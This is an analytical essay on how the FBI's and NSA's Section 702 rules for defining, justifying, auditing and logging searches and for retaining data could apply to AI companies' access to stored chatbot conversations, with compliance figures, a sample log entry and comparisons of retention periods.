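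All of this is secondhand, and the reports don't establish how often analysts used the filters or whether each use ran a new search, as the old FBI filter did. If these tools only narrowed results that were already on the screen, the court has broadened the definition of a query. That would also explain why the Justice Department apparently approved the second FBI filter so soon after shutting down the first, but this is a guess.

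The opinion was still unpublished on November 28. Wyden (2026) told his Senate colleagues on June 3 that it described "serious abuses" of Section 702, and that the administration had refused a request from the Intelligence Committee's leaders to release it by May 15. The 180-day deadline for making important FISC opinions public passed on September 13. In October, Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff gave the government until November 6 to explain the delay.

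On November 24, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) sued the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to get the opinion. According to the complaint, as reported in *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (Rijo, 2026), EPIC requested the document on October 7, and the office agreed on October 15 to handle the request quickly. The office then did not answer two emails asking about its progress.

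The most recent court interpretation of "query" is secret. An AI company could copy the government's definition, but it could not find out how the court now interprets it.

### Scans, clusters and questions put to an AI

An AI company's automated scan only partly fits the FBI's definition of a query. A scan that uses a blocklist to pick out conversations looks like a query because it searches for terms. A classifier scores each message without using a search term, so the definition, read literally, does not cover it. But with either method, a stranger ends up reading the chats of the man who wrote that his boss would be sorry on Friday.

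A search that software runs automatically should still count as a search. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has examined standing alerts in an FBI system that automatically mark intercepted material, and noted that their operation "potentially involved queries". It has also pressed the NSA about a system that can automatically search Section 702 data for the phone numbers and other identifiers that the agency targets under Executive Order 12333. The NSA had not checked whether each of those searches met the Section 702 standard.

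Both the government and the court treated the NSA system's automatic searches as queries. The government told the court that suspending them would "significantly degrade" the agency's intelligence reporting. It later argued that the searches complied with the rules anyway, because the NSA's policies in practice limited its targets under the executive order to people of interest under FISA's narrower definition of foreign intelligence. The court was not fully convinced and asked for more information.

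A log with an entry for every message that a scan reads would be nearly as large as the archive and would not show who looked at what. A company would do better to record each version of the scan once, with what it looks for, how high a score triggers a flag and who approved it. The company would then add an entry whenever the scan sent a conversation to a reviewer or closed an account. If the reviewer then read the man's earlier chats, that would be a new query with his account as the search term.

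The definition of a search is easier to apply to clusters of similar chats. An Anthropic researcher who uses Clio to see what share of conversations are about job applications has not retrieved anybody's conversation, but staff who open the chats under a heading or trace them to accounts have done so. Opening or tracing chats this way is close to what the participants filter did, since somebody selects from a list and gets particular people's messages. The safety team that used Clio to find a spam network would have needed a log entry when it moved from the cluster to the accounts.

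An AI model that reads the archive and answers questions creates a harder problem. Suppose a sales manager asks the model, "Which of our business customers are thinking of leaving?" To answer this single question, which names nobody, the model may run 200 searches, some for the names of companies it found along the way, and read 5,000 conversations before it replies with a paragraph.

The FBI's definition does not cover a search in which the user receives no unminimized information. If a summary reveals that a certain hospital will switch to a competitor in March, the manager has learned what the hospital's staff told the chatbot, even if the company borrows the FBI's idea and argues that the manager received only a summary. A log of only the manager's question would also miss the 200 searches, the same kind of gap that the filter left in the FBI's records.

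A better definition for an AI interaction archive would be based on the result. A query would be any operation, by a person or a program, that selects conversations or accounts and passes them to someone who can read them or to software that can act on them. Passing on information about particular users would also count, so the definition would cover the sales manager's summary but not a chart of topics or a change in the sort order. The company would also have to log the selection of chats for contractors to rate. Copying part of the archive would be a query, and so would searching the copy.

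The company should also drop the distinction between Americans and everybody else. The distinction exists because the Fourth Amendment protects Americans, but an AI company has customers all over the world and often doesn't know their nationality. Even trained FBI agents regularly get the distinction wrong. Logging every query would be simpler and give a user in Berlin the same record as one in Ohio.

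### A sample log entry

The FBI's three required fields show who searched for what and when. They don't show whether the agent found anything or read it. The following entry adds the missing information for an invented search at an invented company, where a reviewer follows up the threat against the former boss:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Entry number | Q-118204 |
| Earlier entry that led to this one | Scan flag F-88317, threat classifier version 14, score 0.93 |
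| Person and tool | Reviewer R-117, using the safety team's AI search assistant |
| Time | November 12, 2026, 14:06 to 14:31 UTC |
| Part of the archive searched | Account A-5520, September 13 to November 12, 2026 |
| Query exactly as typed | "Show me anything about his old boss or about Friday" |
| Searches the assistant ran | "boss", "manager", "fired", "Friday", "gun" |
| Results | Assistant read 61 conversations and displayed 9; reviewer opened 4 (identifiers attached) |
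| Reason | User wrote that a former boss "will be sorry on Friday"; checking for a plan or a weapon |
| Approval | Not required for the 60 days before a flag; team lead must approve anything older |
| What happened next | No threat found; case closed; nothing copied or sent outside the company |

The link to an earlier entry addresses the problem with the participants filter. An auditor could follow the reviewer from the flagged message to the two months of chats around it and see each point where the search widened. The tool field matters because of another problem that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court described. Markings from the FBI's automated alerts may have caused it to keep some intercepted material too long, but the bureau can't tell how much because its system didn't distinguish those markings from others.

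The log should record the assistant's own searches on a separate line. In this example, the reviewer never asked about guns, but the assistant added the word itself. That was probably helpful, but the company would want to know if the assistant had added the name of the man's wife.

Software should fill in everything in the log except the reason for the search, because people forget and they mislabel things when they are in a hurry. It should record queries at the point where conversations leave the archive, so that a new search tool can't bypass the log just because its designers forgot about it. The FBI's old filter left no record because nobody had built recording into that tool. Copies of the archive would need the same logging.

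Such a log would itself be sensitive, because its list of flagged accounts and reasons could embarrass people who had done nothing wrong. The entry therefore holds identifiers instead of the text of the four conversations. The people whose searches the log records should not be able to edit it.

### The CRISPR dispute

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembled CRISPR, a bacterial defense system that biologists have adapted to edit genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system did.

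Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that he did not allege deliberate copying, and that he thought it more likely people had guided the search to a greater extent than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had said it did not train Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team could not access them, according to the New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

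The statement that the biology team cannot access transcripts describes permissions, which can change, and an employee with access can pass something to a colleague without it. A complete access log would show whether anybody at Anthropic had opened the Copenhagen conversations between the day the researchers typed them and the day of the announcement. If there were no entries, Anthropic would have a much stronger answer than a description of its rules. An entry from a biologist a month before the search began would be very hard to explain innocently.

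Most possible entries would be less clear. A safety reviewer might have opened one of the conversations because a classifier wrongly flagged the genetics as an attempt to make a weapon. The log would give the reviewer's name and reason, but not whether the reviewer mentioned the enzymes to anyone else. An empty log wouldn't prove that the idea was Anthropic's own, since its staff could have heard about the Copenhagen work at a conference or from a mutual colleague. Two groups that search the same public DNA databases can also find the same thing independently.

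Under the broader definition, a job that copied conversations into a training set would count as a query, so an auditor could use the log to check whether the Copenhagen chats were included. But the log would not show whether Claude had learned anything about enzymes from them.

Given Mestre's own explanation, an investigator would need a different record to find out how much people guided the search, namely the instructions that Anthropic's staff gave the 950 agents and any corrections the staff made during the 21 hours. A log of every access to customers' chats could show nothing improper even if the staff had told the agents exactly where to look.

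## Reasons and approval before a search, audits after it

A complete log would show that an FBI agent searched for a particular American, but not whether the agent had a good reason. The FBI therefore makes agents write down a reason and get a lawyer's approval before they search Section 702 data for an American. Two groups of auditors check the search afterward. The FBI introduced most of these steps only after its staff had searched for large numbers of Americans without an adequate reason.

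### Purpose, facts and design

A query of Section 702 data must be reasonably likely to retrieve foreign intelligence, which covers threats such as terrorism, spying, weapons proliferation and, since 2024, the international drug trade. Congress ordered a study of the FBI's searches from the Justice Department's internal watchdog, and the resulting DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) divides the standard into three tests:

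1. The agent's purpose must be to find foreign intelligence.
2. The agent must have specific facts that make it reasonably likely the query will find some.
3. The agent must design the query so that it doesn't bring up other material unnecessarily.

Suppose the FBI is investigating the shipping agent in Karachi, and in one recorded call he tells a buyer that his cousin in Ohio will sign for the crates. An FBI agent searches that case file for the cousin's phone number, limiting the search to the three months around the call. This query passes because the FBI agent is looking for information about weapons smuggling, the call provides a specific fact linking the cousin to the crates, and the number and dates exclude most unrelated messages.

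Now suppose a cleaning company sends a new employee to an FBI office, and an analyst types his name into the same system in case something bad turns up. The analyst may sincerely be looking for foreign spies, but no fact connects the cleaner to one, so the query fails the second test. In many of the FBI's improper searches, staff likewise checked whole groups of people for damaging information and used the same justification for everyone.

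A query can also fail because it is badly designed, even when the facts justify a search. If the agent searched for the cousin by a common surname alone, the results would include many strangers. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff list surnames, place names and common words among the terms that can make a query improper when used alone. Picone's "operation" would probably fail for this reason, while "hydrogen peroxide" could pass if the agent searched only the file of a bomb investigation.

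The three tests apply to searches for both Americans and foreigners. Searches for Americans normally also require a written reason and approval. Searches for foreigners don't require a written reason and need approval only in some cases, such as when an agent runs many terms together.

### More than 278,000 improper searches

In May 2023 the government released a FISC opinion from April 2022 that revealed more than 278,000 improper FBI searches, most of them reportedly from 2020 and early 2021. Agents had searched for crime victims, people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, and suspects in the January 6, 2021, attack on the US Capitol. One analyst searched for over 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, on the theory that foreigners were trying to influence it. According to the opinion, the Justice Department found that only eight of the search terms had sufficient ties to foreign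 influence.

The donor search was a batch query, in which an agent runs many terms under a single justification. If one term fails the standard, the department counts every term in the batch as improper, so two bad phone numbers in a list of 50 produce 50 violations. The total of 278,000 therefore overstates the number of unjustified terms, though the donor search adds little to that excess.

Many of these searches seem to have come from confusion. The Justice Department blamed "fundamental misunderstandings" of the standard among FBI staff. Some agents also searched Section 702 data without knowing it, because until mid-2021 their searches included it by default unless they opted out. The FBI had chosen that setting so that agents would be less likely to miss a threat.

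In September 2021 the FISC called the FBI's reading of the standard "unreasonably lenient". Since 2018 the law had required a court order before agents could read the results of certain searches for evidence of ordinary crimes, and the FBI had never asked for one. When the government reported that in three months agents had not run a single search for an American solely to find evidence of a crime, the court wrote that the claim "strains credulity".

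### What an agent does before searching

In April 2024 Congress passed the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA). Much of it codified changes that the FBI had already made.

An agent first has to pass a yearly training course on the rules. The FBI may load only material from targets who are relevant to an open, full national security investigation, which limits the data available to the agent. In 2025, those were about 3% of all Section 702 targets. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that the program collects the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year, so 3% is still thousands of people.

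The agent then has to opt in to the Section 702 data, as the FBI has required since the summer of 2021.

Next, the agent marks whether the term identifies an American and, if so, types a reason. It took the FBI three attempts to get this step right:

- In 2019 it let agents pick a reason from a menu, such as "in contact with a target", which could describe an accomplice or a dentist. The FISC doubted that a menu choice amounted to a statement of facts.
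- In the fall of 2021 it required agents to explain in their own words before they could read the results. Some found ways to read them without writing anything.
- Since September 2023 agents have had to write the explanation before the software will run the search.

The agent also needs approval. RISAA lets either a supervisor or a lawyer give it, but the FBI has so far allowed only lawyers. An approval lasts up to 180 days, and an agent can skip this step if the search could help avert a threat to life or serious injury. The approval form is separate from the search system, and the agent types in the lawyer's name and the date. The software cannot check that the lawyer agreed, so auditors have to check.

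Some searches have additional requirements. The FBI's deputy director must approve queries about American elected officials, candidates, political appointees, political organizations and their prominent members, news organizations and journalists. An FBI lawyer must approve queries about religious organizations and their prominent members. If an agent searches for a member of Congress, the FBI must promptly tell that member and the congressional leadership, unless its director decides that doing so would harm an investigation.

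Before RISAA, the FBI also required a lawyer's approval for searches connected with universities. Congress left universities out of its list, and the FBI dropped the requirement.

RISAA bars political appointees from approving sensitive or batch queries, but within the FBI this ban covers only the director, who is the bureau's sole political appointee according to its personnel office. Dan Bongino, who became deputy director in March 2025, was not a career FBI employee, but the bureau appointed him to a career position, so he could approve searches about journalists and politicians. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found no violations of the ban. Bongino declined its request for an interview.

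A lawyer must approve every batch query, even a short one, and each term must pass the three tests on its own. Batching is reasonable for, say, 50 numbers from a terrorist's phone, because searching for them one at a time would waste a morning.

RISAA also bans searches made only to find evidence of a crime. The exceptions cover threats of death or serious injury, and legal duties such as finding material that prosecutors must give to a defendant. Agents must leave even the permitted searches to technical staff. The FBI ran 114 crime-only searches in 2024. In 2025 it ran 1,081 with terms that identified Americans, although that number may include repeats. The bureau attributes the increase partly to greater duties to disclose evidence. The department has reported no improper crime-only searches since RISAA passed.

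### Audits and penalties

Every week, FBI auditors and Justice Department lawyers separately review the searches that agents marked as concerning Americans. RISAA requires only the Justice Department's audit, according to the government's summary, *How the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA) Strengthens Privacy*. The department's lawyers have no access to the FBI's search system, so they work from logs the FBI sends. They ask agents about anything unclear and report violations to the FISC and Congress.

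The law required the department to audit each search within 180 days, and that duty was to end no later than April 20, 2026. In November the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the CIA director asked Congress to restore Section 702, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). If Congress agrees, it will have to decide whether to restore the audit duty too.

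During the Inspector General's review, the FBI's own audit unit had three full-time employees, three contract auditors and more than a dozen vacant positions. The unit's head resigned in April 2025, a month after the staff learned that the FBI would merge their office into another division and eliminate the head's position. The Inspector General thought the FBI's and the Justice Department's audits largely duplicated each other, but wanted the department to keep checking every search for an American because the department is independent of the bureau.

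An agent who breaks the rules through negligence loses access to FISA data until retrained. After a second negligent search within two years, a lawyer must also approve all of the agent's queries for two weeks to a year. A third leads to a review of whether the agent should have access at all.

Between June 2023 and November 2024, the FBI judged more than 800 cases under these rules. It found negligence in six and referred one employee for possible deliberate or reckless misconduct. In one of the six, an employee had labeled an American a foreigner to avoid writing a reason for the search. The same false label would now also let an agent avoid the lawyer's approval and the full audit.

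### A 98.6% compliance rate

In RISAA's first year, Justice Department lawyers reviewed 9,089 searches that the FBI had marked as concerning Americans. They found that 127 broke the rules, so 98.6% complied. (The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff give 98.66%, which is slightly too high for these counts.)

| Problem | Searches |
|---|---|
| Typing error in the search term | 37 |
| Agent left out a limit on the search or made it too broad | 13 |
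| Too few facts to justify the search | 18 |
| No lawyer's approval | 49 |
| Inadequate written reason | 3 |
| No deputy director's approval for a search about the media | 7 |

Searching for a misspelled name breaks the rules because the agent has no facts about anyone with that name. The 18 searches made without enough facts are more serious. Agents also made 49 searches without approval, which confirms that the software allows this. Almost half of those 49 took place in the first two months, when the approval requirement was new.

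Among the queries the department reviewed, the share that failed the three tests fell from about 9.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022 and under 1% in RISAA's first year.

But the 98.6% covers only searches that agents had marked as concerning Americans. The department also checked samples totaling 11,165 searches marked as concerning foreigners, and 66 of them, or 0.6%, were about Americans. At that rate, every 100,000 searches marked "foreigner" would include about 600 searches about Americans that escape the full audit. The true rate is uncertain, since one employee who relied on outdated guidance made 37 of the 66 mistakes. The 98.6% also excludes searches made through the old participants filter.

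The Inspector General's office relied on the department's lawyers to judge the searches, and it warned that one year is too short to show that the improvement will last. A search can comply with the rules without being useful, so a high compliance rate is not evidence that the agent needed to read the messages.

### Why the number of searches fell

The FBI now counts each search term about an American once, however many times agents run it. For the years since 2022, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff give these totals:

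| Year | FBI | NSA, CIA and National Counterterrorism Center combined |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 | 4,684 |
| 2023 | 57,094 | about 3,800 |
| 2024 | 5,518 | 7,845 |
| 2025 | 7,413 | 7,724 |

People often credit the opt-in setting with an even larger drop within 2021. The FBI ran 3,171,012 searches for Americans in the first half of that year and 223,041 in the second, a fall of 93%, as counted by an older method that includes repeats. In April 2022 the FISC considered the new setting the "only apparent explanation" for a steep decline after the change.

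The board's staff give a better explanation in a footnote. Almost all the searches in the first half of 2021 came from several large batch jobs by one user, who was looking for possible victims of Russian cyberattacks on American infrastructure. The figure would have fallen sharply once that user finished, whatever the default setting.

A fairer comparison leaves out 2021. The FBI searched for 852,894 unique terms in 2020 and 119,383 in 2022, a drop of 86%. The opt-in setting probably caused much of the drop, because it stopped agents from searching the data by accident. But the FBI also introduced lawyer approval for large batches, improved written reasons and new training in those years, so nobody can measure the effect of the setting alone.

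The small rise in 2025 may come partly from the participants filter, since the FBI now counts each use of it as a query.

Sensitive queries rose much faster, from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. The FBI told the board's staff that it had not formally studied why, but suggested "significant operational need" and agents' growing familiarity with the rules. The published totals don't separate queries about journalists from those about politicians or churches. The public can't tell whether the increase came from threats against candidates, which would be reassuring, or from leak investigations, which would not.

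Paul Abbate, the FBI's deputy director until January 2025, told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that he had refused to approve several requests, either because of how they would look or because the FBI could get the information less intrusively. Another witness remembered "two or three" refusals. The FBI keeps no record of the requests it refuses, so nobody can work out how often the approval step stops a search.

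### The NSA's rules

RISAA's approval requirements for searches about Americans apply to the FBI, so the NSA has lighter rules under that law. But the NSA started out stricter, requiring approval for all searches about Americans while the FBI only audited them afterward. By 2018, NSA analysts also had to write down their reasons. The Justice Department reviews every term about an American that the NSA approves.

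The NSA's and FBI's totals are hard to compare. The NSA's numbers are available here only combined with those of the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center, and they include terms that the agencies approved but may never have used. They also leave out the NSA's searches of metadata. If an NSA analyst checked only whom the cousin in Ohio had phoned, the search would not be counted, although the same search by an FBI agent would be.

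An NSA search can also cover much more data than an FBI search, since the FBI has data on only about 3% of the targets. In both 2024 and 2025, the other three agencies together used or approved more terms about Americans than the FBI used. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence attributes most of the increase since 2023 to the NSA's work on terrorism and on cyberattacks against American infrastructure.

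The NSA also searches Section 702 data to see whether foreigners who apply to travel to the United States have links to terrorism or drug trafficking. Those searches don't appear in the totals because the applicants are not US persons. The totals also exclude keyword searches of calls that the agency collected under Executive Order 12333.

### Audit fatigue

Some officials think the rules now discourage searches that agents should be making. The number of search terms fell by 90% between 2023 and 2024, and several FBI and Justice Department witnesses told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that they were highly concerned the bureau might miss a threat. An agent has to write a reason, fill in a long form and wait for a lawyer's approval, and may have to answer auditors' questions weeks later. Many searches find nothing, and some agents reportedly decide that the "juice is not worth the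 squeeze". Some refer to the penalties as "FISA jail".

For sensitive searches the delay can be considerable. Witnesses said that some requests had waited weeks or months for the deputy director.

The best reply to claims that staff are reluctant to run searches is that all the evidence is secondhand. None of the people who run searches told the Inspector General's office that they were reluctant themselves; they had heard about colleagues who were. Since June 2023, one mid-sized field office has required written reasons and a lawyer's approval even for searches about foreigners. Witnesses there said its lawyers were coping and its agents liked having "top cover", meaning a record that somebody had approved what they did.

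The rules were also meant to reduce the number of searches. The FISC wrote in April 2024 that the decline alone showed that the FBI's searches were intruding less on Americans' privacy. But this answers only part of the objection. About 97% of the queries that the Justice Department reviewed in 2022 met the standard, so most of the searches that disappeared after 2023 would probably have been lawful. Neither the FBI, the Justice Department nor the Inspector General has tried to find out whether they would also have been useful, which is the question that matters. They could do so by running the searches that agents skipped in a sample of closed cases and checking what turned up.

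Making searches too burdensome can also put privacy at risk. The Justice Department told the board's staff of anecdotal evidence that some FBI employees may be reading through Section 702 messages instead of running queries. An FBI employee who reads everything the shipping agent in Karachi wrote will see the cousin's messages and those of everyone else the shipping agent knows, without having to record a reason for looking at any of them.

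Some of the burden could be removed without weakening the rules. Each search is audited twice, and one audit would probably be enough. Almost every witness wanted a practice system where agents could learn to write queries without risking a violation, but the FBI's main database is too old to support one.

### What AI companies publish, and what they could copy

AI companies disclose much less about their employees' searches. OpenAI's privacy page for business customers said in 2025 that it gave access to stored conversations only to authorized employees who needed it for engineering support, abuse investigations or legal compliance, and to contractors who reviewed for abuse. Anthropic's help pages said that employees could not open users' conversations by default. The exceptions were chats that users had submitted as feedback and chats that designated safety staff needed to see to enforce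 the company's policies.

Like the FBI's first test, these statements list acceptable purposes. They don't mention a requirement to write down specific facts about the user.

Microsoft described a process closer to the FBI's approval step in its 2025 documentation for the service through which it sells access to OpenAI's models. It wrote that employees who review possible abuse retrieve individual prompts by an identifying number, on secured computers, after a team manager approves the request. Retrieving prompts by number also makes browsing difficult.

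OpenAI and Anthropic hire outside firms to audit their security controls under the SOC 2 standard. These auditors can confirm that a company restricts access as it claims, but they do not judge whether an employee had a good reason to open a particular chat. No major AI company appears to publish how many conversations its staff open, what reasons they give, or how many searches its auditors found unjustified.

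The opt-in setting would be the easiest of the FBI's steps to copy. An engineer investigating a crash often needs only an error code and a time, so the company's internal search tools could leave out conversation text unless the engineer asks for it.

The other steps take staff time. At an invented company where employees run 1,000 searches of users' chats a day, writing a reason might take two minutes, getting a lawyer's approval ten minutes of the lawyer's time, and auditing the search five. With eight-hour days, this would require:

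| Step | Hours a day | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Written reason | 33 | about 4 |
| Lawyer's approval | 167 | about 21 |
| Audit of every search | 83 | about 10 |

Written reasons are worth the effort, provided employees write them in their own words before the search. In the case of the man who threatened his former boss, the reviewer could write a single sentence, because the flagged message contains the facts. A high classifier score should not be enough by itself, because accepting it would be equivalent to accepting a choice from the FBI's old menu.

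Approval is expensive, and waiting for a lawyer could be dangerous when somebody has written that he is about to shoot people. A company could copy the FBI's exception for threats to life and otherwise require approval only when an employee wants to look well beyond the flagged conversation, for example by reading a user's chats from the previous year. A trained team lead could approve most of these requests.

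Batch searches should require approval every time, because one bad decision affects so many people. If OpenAI had rechecked the accounts that it banned for violence but did not report before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the earlier ban would have been a reason specific to each account. A search of everyone who had ever asked about guns would have no such reason and should be refused.

A list of sensitive users is harder for an AI company to copy. The company has a conflict of interest when it searches the chats of a journalist who covers it, a regulator, a competitor's engineer or a former employee who is suing it. But it often doesn't know who its users are, and compiling a register of journalists to protect them would itself be an intrusion. A more modest rule would require senior approval when the employee knows that the user belongs to one of these groups, or when the search term names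 someone who does. Auditors could then look for cases where the employee should have known that the user belonged to one.

The company could audit every search by its own staff. Contractors rate too many conversations to check one by one, so it could audit a sample of those. The FBI's half-dozen auditors reviewed about 175 searches a week, alongside other work. The company could also have a model compare each written reason with what the employee searched for and send mismatches to a person. It should still check a random sample of the rest in case the model misses a pattern.

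AI companies have an advantage in training new reviewers, because they can generate artificial conversations for them to practice on. They could also record refused requests, which the FBI does not do. If a company's approvers refused one request in 5,000, either its employees would be very careful about what they requested or the approvers would be approving requests without checking them. An auditor could find out which by reading a sample of the approved requests.

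## How long conversations are kept

An FBI employee can label an American a foreigner, enter the name of a lawyer who never approved the search, or read through a file without running a query. Training, approvals and audits make this less common, but they all depend on what the employee does. Deletion protects an American's messages whatever the employee does, because nobody can retrieve them from that database afterward, even for a good reason.

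Deletion also protects the cousin from people who ignore the querying rules, such as a hacker who copies the database, and from a future government that loosens those rules. But it also removes useful messages, and an agency has to set the time limit before it knows which ones those are.

### The size of the searchable stock

If a company stores *v* conversations a day and deletes each one after *T* days, the number in its archive settles at

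$$S = v \times T$$

At one million conversations a day, a 30-day limit leaves 30 million in the archive. A five-year limit (1,826 days) leaves about 1.83 billion, or 61 times as many. False hits grow in proportion, so a search that wrongly returned one conversation in a million would bring up 30 by mistake in the smaller archive and about 1,800 in the larger one.

The figure of 61 is based on a constant daily volume. If volume doubled every year, most of the archive would be recent, and a five-year archive would hold only about 17 times as much as a 30-day one.

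The retention limit also determines how much a search can reveal about one person. Five years of someone's chats are more likely than one month's to include a divorce or a serious illness.

### The limits for Section 702 data

Under the NSA's *Minimization Procedures Used by the National Security Agency* (2024), the agency can generally keep Section 702 data for five years, or longer if it decides that a particular item should be kept. The five years start when the certification behind the collection expires, not when the NSA intercepts the message. Because a certification lasts up to a year, the NSA can keep a message intercepted on the first day for almost six years. If it collects messages at a steady rate, the average is five and a half years, so it would hold about 67 times as many messages as an archive that collects at the same rate but deletes them after 30 days.

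Analysts are supposed to destroy some messages sooner. An analyst who opens one of the cousin's emails and sees that it is clearly irrelevant must delete it. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board wrote in its 2014 study that this rarely happened. The rule also doesn't cover emails that nobody opens.

The FBI's *Section 702 Minimization Procedures* (2024) set different periods depending on what the bureau has done with a message:

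| Status of the message | How long the FBI may keep it after the certification expires |
|---|---|
| Nobody has reviewed it | 5 years |
| Somebody has reviewed it but not marked it as useful | 10 years with full access, then 5 more with restricted access |
| It appears to be foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime | No fixed limit |

During the restricted years, an agent who runs a search learns only that a matching message exists, and a senior official at headquarters must approve opening it. This is a sensible way to make old material harder to reach without destroying it.

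The rule in the second row is strange because the FBI can keep a message longer if an agent has read it and found nothing of interest. Once an agent has read the cousin's email about a wedding, the bureau can keep it three times as long as if nobody had read it. The bureau presumably wants a second chance at messages whose importance the first reader missed.

Both agencies can extend these periods. A senior NSA official can decide in writing to keep a whole category of communications longer. The agency must report that decision, which then goes to the FISC. The FBI has a similar power over unreviewed material, but must renew each extension every year.

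The NSA can keep encrypted messages for as long as they are useful for codebreaking. Once it decrypts one, a new five-year period begins, so encrypting a message may lead the agency to keep it longer. At the FBI, only staff who work on codebreaking can open such material.

The NSA also keeps data past the deletion deadline if the Justice Department tells it in writing that a court case may require the data. The agency normally restricts access to people working on the case. Someone who sues over surveillance may therefore cause the NSA to keep the messages they object to for longer.

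The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved slightly revised procedures in March 2025, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence released them that September (ODNI, 2025). None of the changes described in the court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) affected these retention periods. The public rules did become less informative, because the CIA removed several examples of information it may keep indefinitely and planned to move them to internal policies and training. The court's 2026 opinion is still secret, so the periods may have changed since.

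### Purging what the NSA should not have collected

The NSA must destroy some material early because it had no right to collect it. If a message mentions a target but is not to or from that target, the agency must destroy it upon recognizing it. The agency must usually also destroy a conversation if everyone in it turns out to have been in the United States. The director can make exceptions in writing, one message at a time, for reasons such as an imminent threat to life.

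The procedures are more elaborate when a target may have been wrongly chosen. Suppose Justice Department lawyers notify the NSA in writing that they doubt it had enough reason to target the shipping agent in Karachi. Within ten business days, the agency must start identifying everything it collected from his account and adding it to a Master Purge List, which limits how the material can be used. The agency has 90 days to finish. If officials then decide that the targeting was improper, the NSA has 30 days to destroy the material and recall any reports that contain it.

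Recalling reports is difficult because other agencies may have copied them. In February 2025, ODNI was still investigating which systems might contain information from recalled reports and how to remove it.

### The FBI's 72 million undeleted items

A coding error in a November 2020 update to one of the FBI's systems stopped the automatic deletion of emails and chats without attachments. According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, the bureau improperly kept 72,391,011 items. Some were collected under six Section 702 certifications from 2015 and 2016, and others under FISA's older surveillance rules.

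FBI staff opened 130,514 of these items after their deletion dates, or about one in every 555. The bureau passed on information from them 193 times. By December 2024 it had deleted all but 380, which it was keeping because of lawsuits or because it had not finished recalling what it had shared.

The employees who opened the messages may have had good reasons, written them down, and followed every querying rule, since those rules don't require anyone to check a message's age. The failure was in the software that was supposed to make the messages unavailable.

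A company could test for this cheaply. Each month an auditor would search the archive for anything older than the limit, using a tool separate from the deletion software. The search should find only items under a documented exception, and it would easily detect a failure involving 72 million items.

Automated alerts in the same FBI system could cause items to be kept longer, because the deletion software could treat any item an alert had marked as reviewed, and reviewed items get the longer retention period. One alert marked messages as "empty", including some emails with a blank body but information in the header. The FBI turned that alert off in October 2024. The court thought the effect on privacy was probably small because such messages contained little.

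Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center, told Congress that agencies had repeatedly violated limits on retention as well as on collection, searching and sharing. The FBI's coding error supports her claim about retention, although the court described the error as inadvertent. The error is also a reason not to treat a published time limit as proof of deletion.

### Calls collected under Executive Order 12333

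The Section 702 periods don't apply to calls that the NSA intercepts under Executive Order 12333, which account for most known examples of keyword search. *The NSA's New SIGINT Annex* explains that the order lets agencies keep information about Americans only under procedures that the Attorney General has approved.

In December 2014, Congress added a five-year limit on how long agencies can keep communications they collect without a court order, when they can expect some to involve Americans. Agencies can keep a communication longer if it contains foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime, is encrypted, or seems to be entirely between foreigners.

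The head of an agency can also keep material longer to protect national security. Under the statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *Procedures for the retention of incidentally acquired communications*, that official must certify in writing to the congressional intelligence committees what information will be kept, why, for how long and how privacy will be protected. The committees do most of their work in secret, so the public may never learn how often agencies use this exception.

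Justin Amash, then a Republican congressman from Michigan, opposed the provision because he thought it gave warrantless collection a statutory basis it had lacked. He had a point, but the alternative was a limit that the executive branch could change alone. Foreigners still have that weaker protection. President Biden's October 2022 order on signals intelligence gave them the same retention periods as Americans, but a later president can revoke it.

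Deleting a recorded call means deleting its index and transcript as well as the audio. An analyst who still had either one could learn that a caller had said "detonator" after the recording was gone. Outsiders can't check whether the NSA deletes every such file.

### What the AI companies keep

AI companies mostly decide for themselves how long to keep conversations. The terms below date from 2025, and companies revise them often. OpenAI's terms come from its *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) and its help pages, and Anthropic's come from its privacy pages.

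| Type of conversation | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary saved chat | Until the user deletes it | Until the user deletes it |
| Deleted chat | Up to 30 more days | Up to 30 more days |
| Temporary chat | 30 days | 30 days |
| Chat used for training | A copy separated from the account may outlast deletion | Up to 5 years |
| Chat flagged for breaking the rules | Longer if security or the law requires it | Text up to 2 years, classifier scores up to 7 |
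| Programmers' API traffic | 30 days in logs by default | 30 days by default |
| Zero-retention contract | No stored prompts or replies | No stored prompts or replies, but safety results may remain |

OpenAI also let administrators at companies and universities decide how long to keep their own staff's or students' chats.

The first row matters most because few people regularly delete old chats. For everyone else, the 30-day period that companies advertise never applies. A ChatGPT conversation from 2023 about a rash is still searchable in 2026 if the user forgot to delete it.

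By default, Google deleted saved chats with its Gemini chatbot after 18 months, but users could choose another period. It kept temporary chats for up to 72 hours. If a human reviewer had seen a chat, Google could keep a copy for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account, even after the user deleted the original.

In August 2025, Anthropic introduced its five-year retention period for users who allowed training on their chats and kept a 30-day period for those who refused. One setting could make the company keep a conversation about 61 times as long. Anthropic argued that consistent data over a long development cycle would help it build better models and detect misuse. Those are real benefits, but a user who agrees to help improve Claude may not realize that the choice also affects how long the company can search his chats.

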